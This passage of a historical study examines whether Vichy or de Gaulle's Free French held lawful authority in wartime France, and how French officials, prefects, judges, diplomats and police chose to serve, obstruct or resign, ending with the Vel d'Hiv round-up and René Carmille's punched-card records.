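The law of 1872 was the most awkward text for the continuity thesis. If the Republic's laws had survived, so had this one, and it gave the Republic's powers to the departments' delegates. De Gaulle knew of it, since he cited it at the head of the organic declaration. In Guadeloupe, a French island in the Caribbean, the local politician Paul Valentino had already asked the departmental council to apply it in June 1940, but the governor kept the island under Vichy. Vichy saw the danger too. In August 1940 it barred the councils from meeting on their own initiative, and in October it suspended them and passed their powers to the prefects.

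Jurists disagreed about whether the law was still in force. Esmein and Maurice Hauriou believed that the constitution of 1875 had replaced it, though Hauriou was unsure, while Léon Duguit thought it still applied. The larger obstacle was practical. Until the summer of 1944 de Gaulle's side controlled only a handful of departments, mainly in Algeria, so the delegates could not have reached the required half.

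De Gaulle and his opponents both still found the Tréveneuc law of 1872 useful. In February 1943 de Gaulle argued that republican law entitled Algeria's departmental councils to decide on the territory's general administration. He was describing the 1872 law, though he did not name it, and the argument was useful to him against Giraud. In January 1944 Alexis Léger, formerly the senior official at the French foreign ministry and now an exile in the United States, used the law against de Gaulle in a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt. Léger argued that it should determine the post-war government, and that it would be illegal for Washington to recognise de Gaulle beforehand. Roosevelt already held that a French government should rest on an election, and he limited his officials' dealings with the Algiers Committee.

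The Committee considered the law as a basis for the transition and rejected it. The law would have led back towards the Third Republic, which de Gaulle did not want. Many members of parliament had died, and the new authorities meant to exclude hundreds more for their conduct since 1940. The one-month limit was also unrealistic while prisoners of war and deportees were still in Germany. These objections are reasonable, but they are political and practical rather than legal. The Committee claimed to be restoring the Republic's laws, but it set aside the one written for its situation. It instead issued an ordinance on 21 April 1944 that promised a constituent assembly within a year of complete liberation and gave women the vote.

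### The Consultative Assembly and the vote of 1945

By then the Committee had a body that could at least question it, the Provisional Consultative Assembly, which it had created by an ordinance of 17 September 1943. In February 1943 de Gaulle had suggested a national council of everyone who held elected office and was free to attend. The Assembly also included delegates from the Resistance. It met in Algiers from November 1943 to July 1944 and later, with more members, in Paris. Its president was Félix Gouin, one of the 80 who had voted against Pétain.

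The Assembly gave the Committee a public forum that included critics, which Vichy never had, but it could not give the Committee the right to govern. De Gaulle was free to ignore its advice, its Resistance members had not been chosen by voters, and its former deputies had last faced the electorate in 1936. Together with the Resistance council's motion of May 1943, the Assembly was good evidence that the people fighting Vichy inside France accepted de Gaulle, but much weaker evidence that everyone else did.

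De Gaulle kept his promise on 21 October 1945, five months after the German surrender. Voters elected an assembly and answered two questions. The first asked whether the assembly should write a new constitution. A no vote would have brought back the laws of 1875, which fitted the claim that those laws had never lapsed. About 96 per cent voted for a new constitution. On the second question, about two-thirds approved a text, printed on the ballot paper, that limited the assembly's powers and how long it could sit. On 13 November the new assembly unanimously elected de Gaulle head of the government. He resigned in January 1946 after disagreements with its members, and handed over power peacefully.

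The 1945 vote shows at most that the electorate accepted the result of de Gaulle's wartime actions, not that he had authority in 1940. Cassin's side could argue that the nation ratified those actions, since in private law a person can approve what someone did in his name without permission, and the approval then counts from the date of the act. But nobody put the wartime ordinances to the voters. The questions concerned the next constitution, and the ballot gave voters no way to reject what de Gaulle had done in London or Algiers.

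Letting later approval create an earlier title to govern raises a deeper difficulty. If Germany had won the war and Pétain had then carried a referendum on his constitution, the same reasoning would have made his acts of July 1940 lawful from the start. Counting only free votes is right, and it rules out most of the referendums that a victorious Vichy might have held. But the lawfulness of an order given in 1941 would still depend on an event that nobody could observe at the time. Such a rule lets a restored state decide which past acts to honour, but it doesn't help a colonial clerk who has received two contradictory telegrams.

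The clerk could, however, compare how the two men treated their promises. Pétain had promised the nation a vote on a constitution, but within two days of receiving his mandate he adjourned the chambers, the one body that could have held him to it. De Gaulle, who had fewer people to restrain him, had promised to account to the nation for his acts. For most of the war he could have dropped that promise without losing much support among his own followers, yet he repeated it in texts of 1940, 1941, 1942 and 1943. He also continued to treat the laws of 1875 as binding on France until the voters replaced them. His record up to 1941 gave someone at that time a reason to trust him with power temporarily, but it did not make him the Republic's lawful government.

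## Checking who governed in fact and whom other states recognised

An official who found no clear answer in the laws of 1875 could check who controlled his district and which French authority foreign governments dealt with. International lawyers use both tests when two bodies claim to govern one country, and neither depends on how one interprets the vote of 10 July 1940.

### Control in the occupied zone

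In the occupied zone the Germans had the troops, but most of the people who gave orders to French citizens were French. This was because Article III of the armistice gave Germany "all rights of an occupying power" and committed the French government to carrying out the resulting regulations "with the aid of French administration" (translation reprinted by WW2DB). The validity of the instruction to prefects to comply depended on the authority of the cabinet behind it. If Pétain was lawfully prime minister in June 1940, he could tell prefects to cooperate. De Gaulle rejected the Bordeaux cabinet, so in his view a prefect who enforced a German curfew was obeying the enemy.

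The "rights of an occupying power" came from the Hague Regulations of 1907, an international code on land warfare. HaMoked, an Israeli human rights group, summarises article 43 in *(Hague) Regulations Respecting the Laws and Customs of War on Land* (1907) as requiring an occupier to ensure public order and safety while respecting the laws in force, unless absolutely prevented. The occupier governs the territory without gaining legal title to it. Lawyers disagreed about how far the occupier's power went. One Belgian argument was that an occupier could not legislate at all, because his decrees would compete with those of the lawful authority and nobody could resolve the conflict. Most writers accepted some power to legislate, since the words "unless absolutely prevented" would otherwise have no point.

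A French official could check a German order against Article 43 of the Hague Regulations. A curfew near an airfield plainly served the army's safety. The ordinance of 27 September 1940, which required Jews in the occupied zone to register, did not serve that purpose, and French law had not prevented the Germans from keeping order without it.

Article 43 of the Hague Regulations was much less useful against an order from Vichy than against one from the Germans. It protected "the laws in force" but did not specify who could change them during an occupation. De Gaulle's lawyers would have pointed to the law of the Republic as it stood in June 1940. The Germans treated Pétain's government as the French legislator. This suited them because the article restricted only the occupier, so a cooperative French government could enact measures that the Germans had no right to decree.

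German and Vichy rules often covered the same people. On 18 October 1940 the German military commander ordered Jewish businesses in the occupied zone to register and provided for administrators to take them over. In December Vichy set up an office to supervise those administrators, partly to keep the businesses out of German hands. On 22 July 1941 it passed a statute extending the seizures to the unoccupied zone. A Jewish shopkeeper in Paris could thus lose his shop under both a German ordinance and a French statute, to an administrator whom a French official had chosen. Where the rules conflicted, the German ones prevailed, so Vichy's statutes applied in Paris only as far as the Germans allowed.

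Germany governed Paris in the sense that it had ultimate control there, but it did not claim to be the government of France. A French official therefore could not work out whose law to apply from German control alone.

### What changed in November 1942

Article III of the armistice covered only the occupied part of France. No clause allowed German troops to cross the demarcation line, as they did on 11 November 1942, or the Italians to take over most of the south-east. Within three weeks the Germans had disbanded the small army that the armistice had left to Vichy, and French sailors had scuttled the fleet at Toulon to keep the Germans from taking it. North and West Africa had gone over to the Allies.

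Until November 1942, Vichy could claim to govern some territory that no foreign army occupied. After that, its officials still collected taxes and issued ration cards in the south, but the government could no longer refuse German demands. Lawyers who apply the test of effective control normally require a government to act independently. By that standard, Vichy failed in Paris from the start and everywhere from November 1942.

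### Allied plans for liberated France

Control became contested again in 1944, this time between de Gaulle and the Allies. Roosevelt doubted that de Gaulle spoke for the French and did not want to install him by force. At the start of 1943, in *President Roosevelt to the British Prime Minister (Churchill)*, he proposed dealing with local Frenchmen "on a local basis" and replacing any who "won't play ball". By late that year he was leaning towards a "wholly military occupation", according to the Office of the Historian's *The President to the Secretary of State*.

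The Algiers Committee gave the Allies a draft agreement on civil administration in September 1943 and got no answer for months. In January 1944 its foreign commissioner, René Massigli, warned that without an agreement the Allies would have to deal with Vichy or run France themselves. The Americans replied in March 1944 with a directive, described in ibiblio's *Relations With the Occupied Countries*, that let Eisenhower decide "where, when and how" French citizens would administer the country. He could consult the Committee and let it install officials, provided it promised not to hold power indefinitely, to restore French liberties and to let the people choose their government. He could not deal with Vichy. Roosevelt approved the directive without the agreement of the British, who wanted to concede more to de Gaulle.

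Historians disagree about when the Allies gave up the idea of a military government in France like the one in Italy. Many cite a cable of 14 March 1944 in which Eisenhower's chief of staff, Walter Bedell Smith, wrote that they must avoid one. *Dubious Liberators* disputes the view, based on this cable, that the Allies had abandoned the plan months before the landings. Eisenhower's instructions of 25 May partly support both sides. They ruled out military government but included a draft proclamation setting up Allied military courts, for use if a commander could not get the French courts working.

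The sharpest quarrel was about banknotes. The Allies had printed special francs in Washington for their troops, and someone had to declare them legal tender, which is normally a government's job. HyperWar's *Relations With the French, June-September 1944* relates that Eisenhower doubted that he had the legal right to do so. De Gaulle, who reached London two days before the landings, was so angry that he forbade the 180 French liaison officers trained for civil administration to sail with the first troops, then allowed twenty to go. Roosevelt opposed asking de Gaulle to endorse the notes but told Churchill that de Gaulle could sign a statement in any capacity he liked, "even to that of the King of Siam". People in Normandy mostly used the notes despite the dispute.

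### Bayeux and the Commissioners of the Republic

De Gaulle settled who would govern liberated France by putting his own officials in place before the Allies had agreed to them. The Algiers Committee began preparing in October 1943, when it appointed Commissioners of the Republic, regional representatives ranking close to ministers. They were to restore republican law and prevent a gap in authority that the Allied armies or local Resistance committees might fill. Time reported in the summer of 1944 that the Committee had authorised its representatives to publish laws in their zones and to grant pardons, a power French law normally reserved for the head of state. The commissioners' regions largely followed those Vichy had drawn. Victor Le Gorgeu, whom Vichy had removed as mayor of Brest, became commissioner at Rennes.

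The commissioner for Rouen could not reach his post, so de Gaulle chose François Coulet, a diplomat, for the first liberated strip of Normandy. In a cable of 12 June, which Revue Politique quotes, he asked Algiers to announce the appointment publicly and with a good deal of show. De Gaulle landed near Courseulles on 14 June, received a noisy welcome in Bayeux, and left Coulet there when he went back.

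Coulet had no agreement with the Allies and little force of his own. He dismissed Pierre Rochet, the sub-prefect Vichy had appointed, and replaced him with Raymond Triboulet, the secretary of the local liberation committee. He did not punish Rochet, and according to *Time* he hinted at another job for him elsewhere. According to Theatrum Belli's *In memoriam François Coulet*, Coulet asked the banks to accept the Allied notes but not to pay them out again. By early July General Marie-Pierre Koenig, de Gaulle's commander in Britain, had assured Eisenhower's staff that people could even pay taxes with them.

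At Cherbourg the new mayor took office under an Algiers ordinance that called for replacing Vichy's men with officials appointed or elected before September 1939. According to a press report reprinted in *Operation OVERLORD (1944)*, the Allied civil affairs staff looked on with approval. They had good reason to approve, because they did not have to run the towns that Coulet ran.

A British liaison officer who toured the beachhead between 9 and 12 June found that people there saw de Gaulle as the "natural and inevitable leader". They were unsure whether he headed a government, but the officer was certain they would accept him if he landed as the head of one. These findings are better evidence than the cheering at Bayeux because they predate de Gaulle's arrival, but they cover only a few towns behind an Allied front line.

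In Paris it was less clear how much de Gaulle's control depended on the Allies. The American corps commander told Koenig on 28 August that he was handing the city over to the French. Koenig replied that French authorities alone had administered it since the 25th. Yet Eisenhower later recalled that de Gaulle had asked him for two American divisions as a show of force to establish his position. When Eisenhower published this in 1948, de Gaulle denied it and said that the crowds of 25 August had already recognised his government. An American division did march through the city on 29 August, on its way to the front.

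If Eisenhower's memory was right, de Gaulle also governed with the help of a foreign army, as he had accused Vichy of doing. But the Germans vetoed French laws and took hostages in the territory they occupied, while the Allies left French administration to French officials and kept the final word only on military matters.

### Recognition by other states

Recognition is a government's decision to treat a body as the government of another country. It comes in degrees. United Press' *French group backed as authority by U.S* explained to American readers in July 1944 that recognition de facto accepts that a situation exists, without full legal and diplomatic acceptance, which lawyers call recognition de jure. The three main Allies reached each stage at different times:

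| State | Relations with Vichy | De Gaulle's movement, 1940–42 | Algiers Committee, August 1943 | Provisional Government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Ended July 1940, after the British attack on the French fleet at Mers-el-Kébir | Leader of all Free French who rallied to him, June 1940 | Conditional recognition | 23 October 1944 |
| United States | Embassy until November 1942 | Partner for consultation on the war, July 1942 | Conditional recognition, in narrower terms | 23 October 1944 |
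| Soviet Union | Embassy until June 1941 | Leader of all Free French, September 1941 | Representative of the French Republic's state interests | 23 October 1944 |

In the spring of 1941, Vichy hosted far more embassies than Free France. The United States and the Soviet Union had ambassadors there, the Pope had an envoy, and Canada also kept up relations. Britain had no embassy but exchanged messages with Pétain's ministers through a Canadian diplomat. By the end of 1942 all the major Allies had left, although the validity of the July 1940 vote had not changed.

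Foreign powers kept embassies at Vichy largely to serve their own interests. Roosevelt sent Admiral William Leahy there as ambassador mainly to keep the French fleet and the African bases out of German hands. The Soviet Union was still Hitler's partner in 1940, and its relations with Vichy ended only when Vichy broke them off, a week after Germany invaded Soviet territory in 1941. The United States also dealt with both French sides at once. In the spring of 1942 it opened a consulate in de Gaulle's territory at Brazzaville while keeping its embassy at Vichy, on the ground that de Gaulle's officials controlled that part of Africa.

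In August 1943 the United States recognised the Committee as administering the overseas territories that acknowledged its authority, but stated that this was not recognition of "a government of France or of the French Empire". The Office of the Historian's *The Acting Secretary of State to the Consul General at Algiers (Wiley)* gives the full text. Roosevelt and Churchill had failed to agree on common wording at their conference in Quebec, so each issued his own statement. *Time* had reported that five governments in exile (Belgium, Luxembourg, Czechoslovakia, the Netherlands and Yugoslavia) had already accepted the Committee as representing France. Governments in exile had an obvious interest in the principle that a lawful authority can survive abroad. The Soviet government had been ready to recognise the Committee in June and waited only because the British asked it to.

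The United States gave a principled reason for withholding recognition. In *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Harriman)*, published by the Office of the Historian, Secretary of State Cordell Hull instructed his ambassador in Moscow to explain that the United States wanted to avoid anything that might impair the French people's free choice of leaders after the liberation. That is a serious argument, because recognition brings money, arms and prestige, which give a general an advantage before an election. But the United States had not applied the same standard to Pétain, to whom it sent an ambassador even though he had never put his constitution to a vote. Its policy also delayed decisions on money and administration in 1944 until the troops were ashore, because there was no agreed French government.

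Allied recognition then gradually followed events on the ground. Papers Past's *Liberated France* reported that four Allied governments in London accepted the title "Provisional Government of the French Republic" in mid-June. On 11 July Roosevelt said he would treat the Committee as the working authority for civil administration until elections. He left room for rival French groups to make claims, but no significant group did. Anthony Eden, the British foreign secretary, signed an agreement on civil administration with Massigli on 25 August, the day Paris was liberated, according to Dominion's *French Agreement Signed* (1944).

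Hull told Roosevelt on 17 September that it was time to consider recognising "the de facto French authority", in a memorandum reprinted in *Québec Conference 1944 (OCTAGON)* (1944). He wanted to keep the word "provisional" until France had held general elections. In October Cranborne gave the Australian prime minister Britain's reasons for recognition, in *Cranborne to Curtin*. The French were cooperating well with the Allied command, and Eisenhower was prepared to hand over a large part of the country as an "interior zone" under French civil administration. Neither reason concerned the constitution of 1875 or the vote of 1940. Stalin welcomed the decision on 22 October, and the three powers announced it the next day. De Gaulle said, according to *Time*, that everybody was glad to see the French government "now called by its right name".

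Recognition settled some legal questions outside France. Courts in Britain and the United States generally leave it to their own government to say who governs a foreign country, and they treat the decrees of the body it names as that country's law. In 1920, for example, an English judge refused to give effect to the Soviet authorities' seizure of timber from its owners because Britain had not recognised the Soviet government. Britain then recognised it de facto, and in 1921 the Court of Appeal reversed the judgment, treating the recognition as reaching back to when the Soviet government took power. A bank in London or New York that held a French refugee's money during the war therefore had to know whom its own foreign ministry recognised. A later recognition could still change which decrees courts would treat as having been law at the time.

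## Deciding whether to serve: what officials did

A French official in 1940 had to decide whose decrees to follow without waiting for a foreign ministry to settle the question. He could stay and obey, stay and obstruct, resign, or join Free France. If he obeyed, he faced no penalty at first but might have to answer for it if Vichy lost. If he obstructed, he risked dismissal, prison or deportation for as long as he kept it up. If he resigned, he lost his salary and someone else took his post. Joining de Gaulle meant exile, perhaps a death sentence in his absence, and leaving his family within Vichy's reach. Many officials never got to choose, because within days of taking power the regime began deciding which of them to keep.

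### The dismissals of 1940

On 17 July 1940 Pétain's government issued two laws on public employment. One barred anyone without a French father from it. The other let the government dismiss any state employee by decree, without giving a reason. This second law was due to expire on 31 October, but Vichy kept extending it until the regime fell, and officials coined the word *juilletisation* ("July-ing") for dismissal under it. Pétain made both laws with the legislative power he had granted himself six days earlier, so an official who considered that grant void also had to consider his dismissal void, though this did not restore his salary.

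*Faire des choix*, a volume edited by Baruch on officials under Europe's dictatorships, includes a study by the historian Tal Bruttmann of how the laws worked in the Isère, the department around Grenoble. Vichy retired the prefect and replaced him with Raoul Didkowski, who had worked in ministers' private offices under the Popular Front, the left-wing coalition that won the election of 1936. Didkowski had run the national police in June, so the post was a demotion and he needed to regain his standing. By mid-October he had removed nine of the prefecture's own staff, including two of its four heads of division.

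His circulars to town halls and hospitals led to another 109 dismissals. Those who lost their jobs included a road-mender with "extremist ties" and a typist related to a deputy who had voted against Pétain on 10 July. Grenoble dismissed 21 policemen as "incapable" or "unworthy". Bruttmann suspects that these dismissals were a political purge of a force that had worked under Socialist mayors, but the files rarely give more than a word or two of explanation, and some of the men may have been bad at their jobs. A law of October 1940 also stopped the state from hiring married women and let it put those it already employed on unpaid leave.

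Didkowski also sent his instructions to the company that ran Grenoble's trams. Its chairman replied that the law did not cover his staff. The prefect agreed that no legal text required the company to dismiss anyone, but asked the chairman to do it anyway.

By Baruch's count, Vichy excluded 2,910 Jewish officials under the statute of 3 October 1940 and 512 more under a second statute in June 1941, as well as about 3,000 in Algeria. On 16 December 1940, three days before the deadline for applying the first statute, senior officials from several ministries met in a Vichy hotel to review progress. Drawing on archives, Perraud (2024) describes in *France, 1940* how fussily they applied the text.

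The conduct of Victor Pironon, the schools inspector in the Isère, shows how much discretion an official had. In early October he told the prefect that he had nobody to propose for dismissal under the July law. A few weeks later his superiors asked him to list Jewish teachers by 15 November. He found five, sent each a form asking about their grandparents to check that they met the statute's definition of a Jew, and delivered the list three days early. The statute allowed exemptions for exceptional services in literature, science or the arts. Before all the replies were in, Pironon reported that none of his staff could claim one, although one of the five, Catherine Schulhof, who taught physics and natural sciences, had founded a Braille press that had won a prize from the Académie française. The ministry made him an inspector general on 18 November.

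### The prefects

Vichy replaced its prefects unusually fast. Baruch (2021), in *Vichy et les préfets*, gives 57.2 prefects a year for the regime, against 14.9 for the Third Republic and 25.2 for the Fourth. These rates are the number of men who held the office divided by the length of each regime, so roughly 230 men served Vichy as prefects in four years, in a country of about ninety departments. All the large prefectures except Lille had new heads within months. Émile Bollaert in Lyon, a close ally of Herriot, lost his post at 50. Other dismissed prefects fared better, and one went to run a Paris hospital.

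The rates come from the political scientist Luc Rouban, who compiled the careers of the 2,285 prefects who served between 1870 and 1997. He used a biographical dictionary, official directories and archives, and compared eight periods by age, education, region, social background and career. Vichy's prefects were much like the Republic's. They were 44.7 years old on average at appointment, compared with 43.6 before, and four in five had studied law. But more of them came from modest families, and 6 per cent were military men, six times the earlier share. About 22 per cent held a doctorate in law, the highest share of any period.

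Baruch wonders whether those doctorates help to explain the "legicentrism" he finds among Vichy's senior officials, meaning their habit of treating a statute as settling the question. Rouban's data can't test this because he recorded only the men who held office, so they can't be compared with those who refused it. Vichy may also simply have preferred to appoint men with qualifications. The figures do show that the regime drew its prefects largely from men the Republic had trained.

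Jean Moulin, the prefect remembered in France as a resister, did not resign either. In June 1940 German officers at Chartres beat him to make him sign a false statement accusing French African troops of atrocities, and he cut his own throat rather than risk giving in. He survived and continued to run the department under the Germans and Vichy until the government dismissed him that November. He reached London in the autumn of 1941, and de Gaulle sent him back to unite the resistance movements. In May 1943 the council he had brought together passed a motion that greatly strengthened de Gaulle's claim to speak for France. The Germans caught him a month later, and he died after being tortured. Most of his former colleagues were still in office that year.

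Some officials who stayed in their posts obstructed the regime. From the spring of 1942, Pierre-Henry Rix, sub-prefect at Bastia in Corsica, worked to make the island's Jews Turkish nationals on paper, which kept them out of the round-ups. Édouard Bonnefoy, whom Vichy appointed prefect of three departments in turn, worked for the Resistance until the Gestapo arrested him in Lyon in May 1944. He died after being deported to the Neuengamme camp. The number of other officials who resisted is unknown. In a written answer published by the Assemblée nationale, the minister for the civil service said he had no data on how many officials Vichy had punished for opposing it.

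Officials' own accounts are unreliable. Baruch found a prefect, a genuine resister, who had lost his post in October 1940. In August 1942 the prefect asked Laval for a new one, arguing that his removal had been only "symbolic". After the war he told a Socialist minister that Vichy had dismissed him because it rightly saw him as an enemy.

### The oath and Paul Didier

In 1941 the regime's constitutional acts imposed a loyalty oath on ministers and senior dignitaries in January, on soldiers and judges in August, and on officials generally in October. Gisborne Herald's *Oath to Retain* (1941), a news-agency item from Vichy, noted the important change that they would swear fidelity to Pétain "instead of France". Diplomats had to copy out the oath by hand twice. Anyone who broke it faced the loss of political rights, internment or detention in a fortress.

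The Paris judges took the oath of loyalty to Pétain in two ceremonies on 2 September 1941. At the second, the clerk called the names of the 212 judges and prosecutors of the Seine tribunal, and one by one they raised their right hands and said "I swear it". But when he called Paul Didier, Didier said loudly that he refused. After a silence, the clerk went on to the next name.

Jean (2022), in *Paul Didier, le juge qui a dit publiquement non à Pétain*, reconstructs what led up to this. Didier had run the ministry's naturalisation service under the Popular Front and exhausted himself doing it. In July 1940 Vichy ordered a review of every naturalisation since 1927, and that autumn it gave his post to a colleague, Henri Corvisy, and demoted him to ordinary judge. So he had already lost the kind of career that others protected by taking the oath. Didier also tended to take legal principle literally.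 In 1919 he had delayed his own first appointment because he thought a man could not be a judge in the morning and a soldier under orders in the evening.

Joseph Barthélemy, by then Pétain's justice minister, removed Didier on 4 September. Police arrested him two days later, and he spent three months in detention, mostly in the camp at Châteaubriant. On 22 October he watched guards take away 27 fellow prisoners, whom the Germans had chosen as hostages, to be shot. The authorities released him in December, partly because Corvisy intervened, and kept him under house arrest in the south until the Liberation. Nobody in the legal world protested his treatment.

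The judges in the Resistance all swore the oath. One of them, Max Gibert, wrote in his memoirs that it was a trap. Vichy had already removed the Freemasons, he explained, and now wanted to expose the remaining republican sympathisers and replace them with reliable men. Gibert murmured the words, as did René Parodi, a prosecutor who had been in the Resistance since October 1940 and who died in prison in 1942 after the Gestapo tortured him. Gibert called Didier's refusal magnificent but wondered if it had been reasonable, since Didier could no longer help anyone while under house arrest in the south.

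Didier told nobody beforehand that he would refuse to swear, not even his wife, and Gibert confirms that the resisters were astonished. After the war, a story circulated that the resisters had agreed that one of them should refuse on behalf of all, but Jean says it is false. A prosecutor told the story at a ceremony in Didier's memory in 1961, after explaining to Didier's son that he did not want to embarrass judges who had sworn and were still serving.

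The Free French never held the oath against judges, and de Gaulle honoured men who had sworn it. If Pétain had no power to issue constitutional acts, a promise made under one bound nobody, so a judge could reasonably swear and then ignore it. But that argument excused only judges who did ignore it, and of the 211 who swore at the Seine tribunal that day, a handful were using the oath as cover. Defence lawyers at the postwar trials knew this and regularly cited Didier to discredit the judges facing them. Jean (2024) recalls that as late as 1996 the senator Michel Charasse refused to answer an investigating judge, remarking that he himself had never sworn an oath to any Marshal Pétain.

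### Governors and diplomats

Colonial governors could do more than refuse to serve, because they could bring their territories with them when they changed sides. Félix Éboué, the governor of Chad, was a Black official from French Guiana who had risen through the colonial service. On 26 August 1940, he and the local military commander declared for de Gaulle. He had practical as well as principled reasons. Chad had no coast and traded through British Nigeria, so loyalty to Vichy would have cut it off from its markets. Vichy dismissed Éboué and sentenced him to death in his absence, while de Gaulle promoted him that November to governor-general of French Equatorial Africa.

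Éboué's neighbours decided differently. Georges Masson, the governor of Gabon, declared for de Gaulle a few days after Éboué but changed his mind under pressure from his own side. Free French troops took the colony in November, and Masson killed himself soon afterwards. Pierre Boisson, Éboué's former superior, held Dakar for Vichy in September and fired on de Gaulle's expedition. All three men had made their careers under the Republic and based their decisions on the same few telegrams.

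The diplomats are a fairer test of willingness, because most of them were already abroad and did not have to cross a guarded frontier to join de Gaulle. Fewer than twenty, mostly junior, joined him in 1940, according to a chapter by the retired diplomat Denis Bauchard in Baruch's volume. One of them, François Coulet, whom de Gaulle later installed at Bayeux, wrote at the end of that year that the diplomatic service had rivalled the navy in docility. Raymond Brugère, the French minister in Belgrade, had cabled on 17 June, before the armistice or any constitutional act, that he would not serve a government that capitulated.

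Bauchard writes that those who stayed did so because of their families and careers, because they feared exile, and because nearly every foreign state was still dealing with Vichy. De Gaulle also offered poor prospects. In a passage of his memoirs reprinted in the Conseil d'État's *Personnes, institutions, réseaux*, he recalled seeing himself in June 1940 as alone and stripped of everything. He was not recruiting diplomats either, and when Roland de Margerie offered his services in London, the general seems to have encouraged him to take up his post as consul general in Shanghai. François Charles-Roux, the ministry's senior official, meanwhile shielded the staff from political reprisals, and resigned after Pétain met Hitler at Montoire.

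Departures increased from late 1941 and became frequent after November 1942. In March 1943 Vichy punished about fifty diplomats at once. The ambassador in Madrid, François Piétri, warned Laval that his colleagues expected a new French government and that "the interest of one's career" now lay with Algiers. Henri Hoppenot, who represented de Gaulle's side in Washington, also suspected that the men who came to him were thinking of their careers.

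### The reasons they gave

After the war, Marcel Peyrouton, the interior minister who signed the first statute on Jews, defended himself with the argument from legality. He told his judges that he was a civil servant, neither for nor against the Republic, and that if he had asked himself whether he supported it, he would have had to ask 35 times in 35 years.

The argument that the law bound officials to serve has some force. An administration could not work if every clerk reviewed the constitution each time the cabinet changed, and in July 1940 Vichy could point to a president's signature and 569 votes. But the record does not show the conduct this argument implies. Officials who served only because the law bound them would have done no more than it required, whereas Didkowski extended the dismissals to a tram company and Pironon beat his own deadline. They would also have decided whether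 to stay or leave on legal grounds. Pétain's mandate was no more or less valid in March 1943 than it had been two years earlier, yet far more diplomats left.

They could fairly have replied that something else had changed, since the Germans had occupied the south and a government that could refuse them nothing had lost its claim to govern. That was a good reason to leave in November 1942, but the Allied landings that month also made leaving the safer choice. We therefore cannot tell from the dates which men had lost faith in Vichy's independence and which had lost faith in a German victory. Brugère's and Éboué's motives are clearer, because both men acted while Germany was winning.

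Career interests explain a good deal of why officials served, though few openly gave them as a reason. The historian Laurent Joly examined two offices that ran anti-Jewish policy, one in the Paris police and the other the General Commission for Jewish Questions, which Vichy set up in 1941. According to Mediapart's account of his work, both politics and the routine demands of bureaucracy drove the staff.

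Most officials who had to defend themselves argued that they had served to protect people. Yves Bouthillier, finance minister until 1942, dedicated his memoirs to the staff who had been "generous enough to serve". Maurice Papon, who had helped organise deportations from Bordeaux as secretary general of the Gironde prefecture, claimed that he had stayed to help the Resistance and to lessen the harm of direct German rule, according to Palgrave's *The Banality of Judgment*. The protection argument is about consequences, so it can be tested against the largest operation in which French officials took part.

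### The Paris police file and July 1942

In October 1940 Jews in and around Paris had to register at French police stations under the German ordinance of 27 September, and nearly 150,000 did. André Tulard, an official at the Paris Prefecture of Police, had his staff copy the declarations onto cards. They filed the cards in separate sets by name, address, nationality and occupation, so that a policeman could look up one person, every Polish Jew, or every registered Jew in one street.

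The police first used the file for mass arrests in 1941, and took only men. On 14 May they summoned foreign Jews with a green slip of paper and interned those who came. In August French police under German command arrested 4,232 men, 1,500 of them French, and in December German police with French help arrested 743 more, according to Akadem.

In the summer of 1942 the Germans planned to deport 90,000 Jews from France within three months and demanded 40,000 from Vichy. Mémoire d'Auschwitz (2022) reports that in early July René Bousquet, the head of Vichy's police, agreed to supply that number on condition that the people were foreign or of foreign origin.

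The Prefecture pulled 27,400 cards, but its clerks had not cross-checked them properly. The history teachers' association APHG cites Joly's finding that some 2,500 were for people already under arrest, many since the previous year's green-slip summons. On some cards a policeman had pencilled "unknown at this address", and a colleague had later added the date of the earlier arrest.

On 16 and 17 July French policemen went door to door, taking single people and childless couples to the camp at Drancy and families to the Vélodrome d'Hiver, an indoor cycling track. By their own count, the police arrested 13,152 people, including more than 4,000 children. Rayski (2012), in *16 et 17 juillet 1942 La rafle du Vélodrome d'Hiver*, rounds the total to fourteen thousand. On either figure, about half of the cards led to no arrest.

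Obstruction by officials accounts for some of that gap. Yad Vashem France's *Désobéir pour sauver* (2020), an exhibition honouring police who helped Jews, credits warnings from policemen with saving thousands from arrest. It also says that seven officials in the foreigners' office of the Nancy police saved more than 350 people from a similar round-up. An exhibition of this kind may overstate the role of the police, and there were other reasons why people were not at home. The file was out of date, and rumours and clandestine leaflets had spread. Many men had gone into hiding and left their families at home, because every earlier raid had spared women and children. But the Nancy figures are hard to explain without the officials' help. They could warn people only because they still worked in the office that held the names.

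Bousquet's bargain is much harder to defend. He could say that he had handed over foreign Jews to spare French ones, and Vichy's defenders still point out that about three quarters of the Jews in France survived the war, citizens at a higher rate than foreigners. But the Germans had at first asked only for people aged 16 and over, and Laval proposed deporting younger children too. Most of the children arrested in Paris had been born in France and were French citizens, so the agreement failed even people it was supposed to protect.

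The protection argument also assumes that the Germans would otherwise have made the arrests themselves, and more brutally. They had few police of their own in France, which is why they had turned to Bousquet. Chemins de mémoire's *Les grandes rafles de Juifs en France* dates a reversal of public opinion to the raids of summer 1942, and bishops protested from the pulpit. In September Laval told the SS that he could not go on delivering Jews at the same rate, and the Germans accepted a slower pace because they needed his police for other purposes. That does not prove that a flat refusal in July would have worked, but it shows that Vichy had bargaining power, which it had used in July to negotiate over which Jews to hand over.

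### René Carmille's punched cards

The most disputed case of obstruction concerns René Carmille, an army comptroller who ran the national statistics service from Lyon. He had long believed that the state should number its citizens. In the 1930s he visited Dehomag, IBM's German subsidiary, and in 1934 he proposed a twelve-digit number to help with mobilisation. After the defeat he gathered all the punched-card machines he could find. In November 1940 he set up a demographic service, which became the National Statistics Service in October 1941, and he gave each person a thirteen-digit number, the origin of the modern French social security number. The army had also secretly approved using his files to call up French soldiers again when the time came.

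A punched card stores each answer as a hole in a given column, and a machine can pull out every card with a hole in the same place. If one column recorded whether a person was Jewish, the machine's operator could produce a list of Jews without reading the forms. Carmille's service handled two sets of records that would have made this possible, and popular accounts often treat them as one.

One was his own survey of July 1941, which covered working-age people in the unoccupied zone. Its eleventh question asked whether they were "of Jewish race". The other was the census of Jews that Vichy had ordered in June. Its forms belonged to the General Commission for Jewish Questions.

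The most widely repeated claim, about the survey, is that Carmille reprogrammed his machines never to punch column 11 and so saved thousands of Jews from deportation. Marginal Revolution's *Hacking the Nazis* (2017) quotes this from a newspaper of the engineers' institute IEEE. La Jaune et la Rouge, the magazine of the École polytechnique's alumni, published a more careful defence in 2020, mainly about the Commission's census. Carmille's regional offices in Clermont-Ferrand and Limoges received about 110,000 forms, and he gave oral orders to delay the work. After three years of stalling, the service had produced only an anonymous statistical table, which was still unfinished in February 1944.

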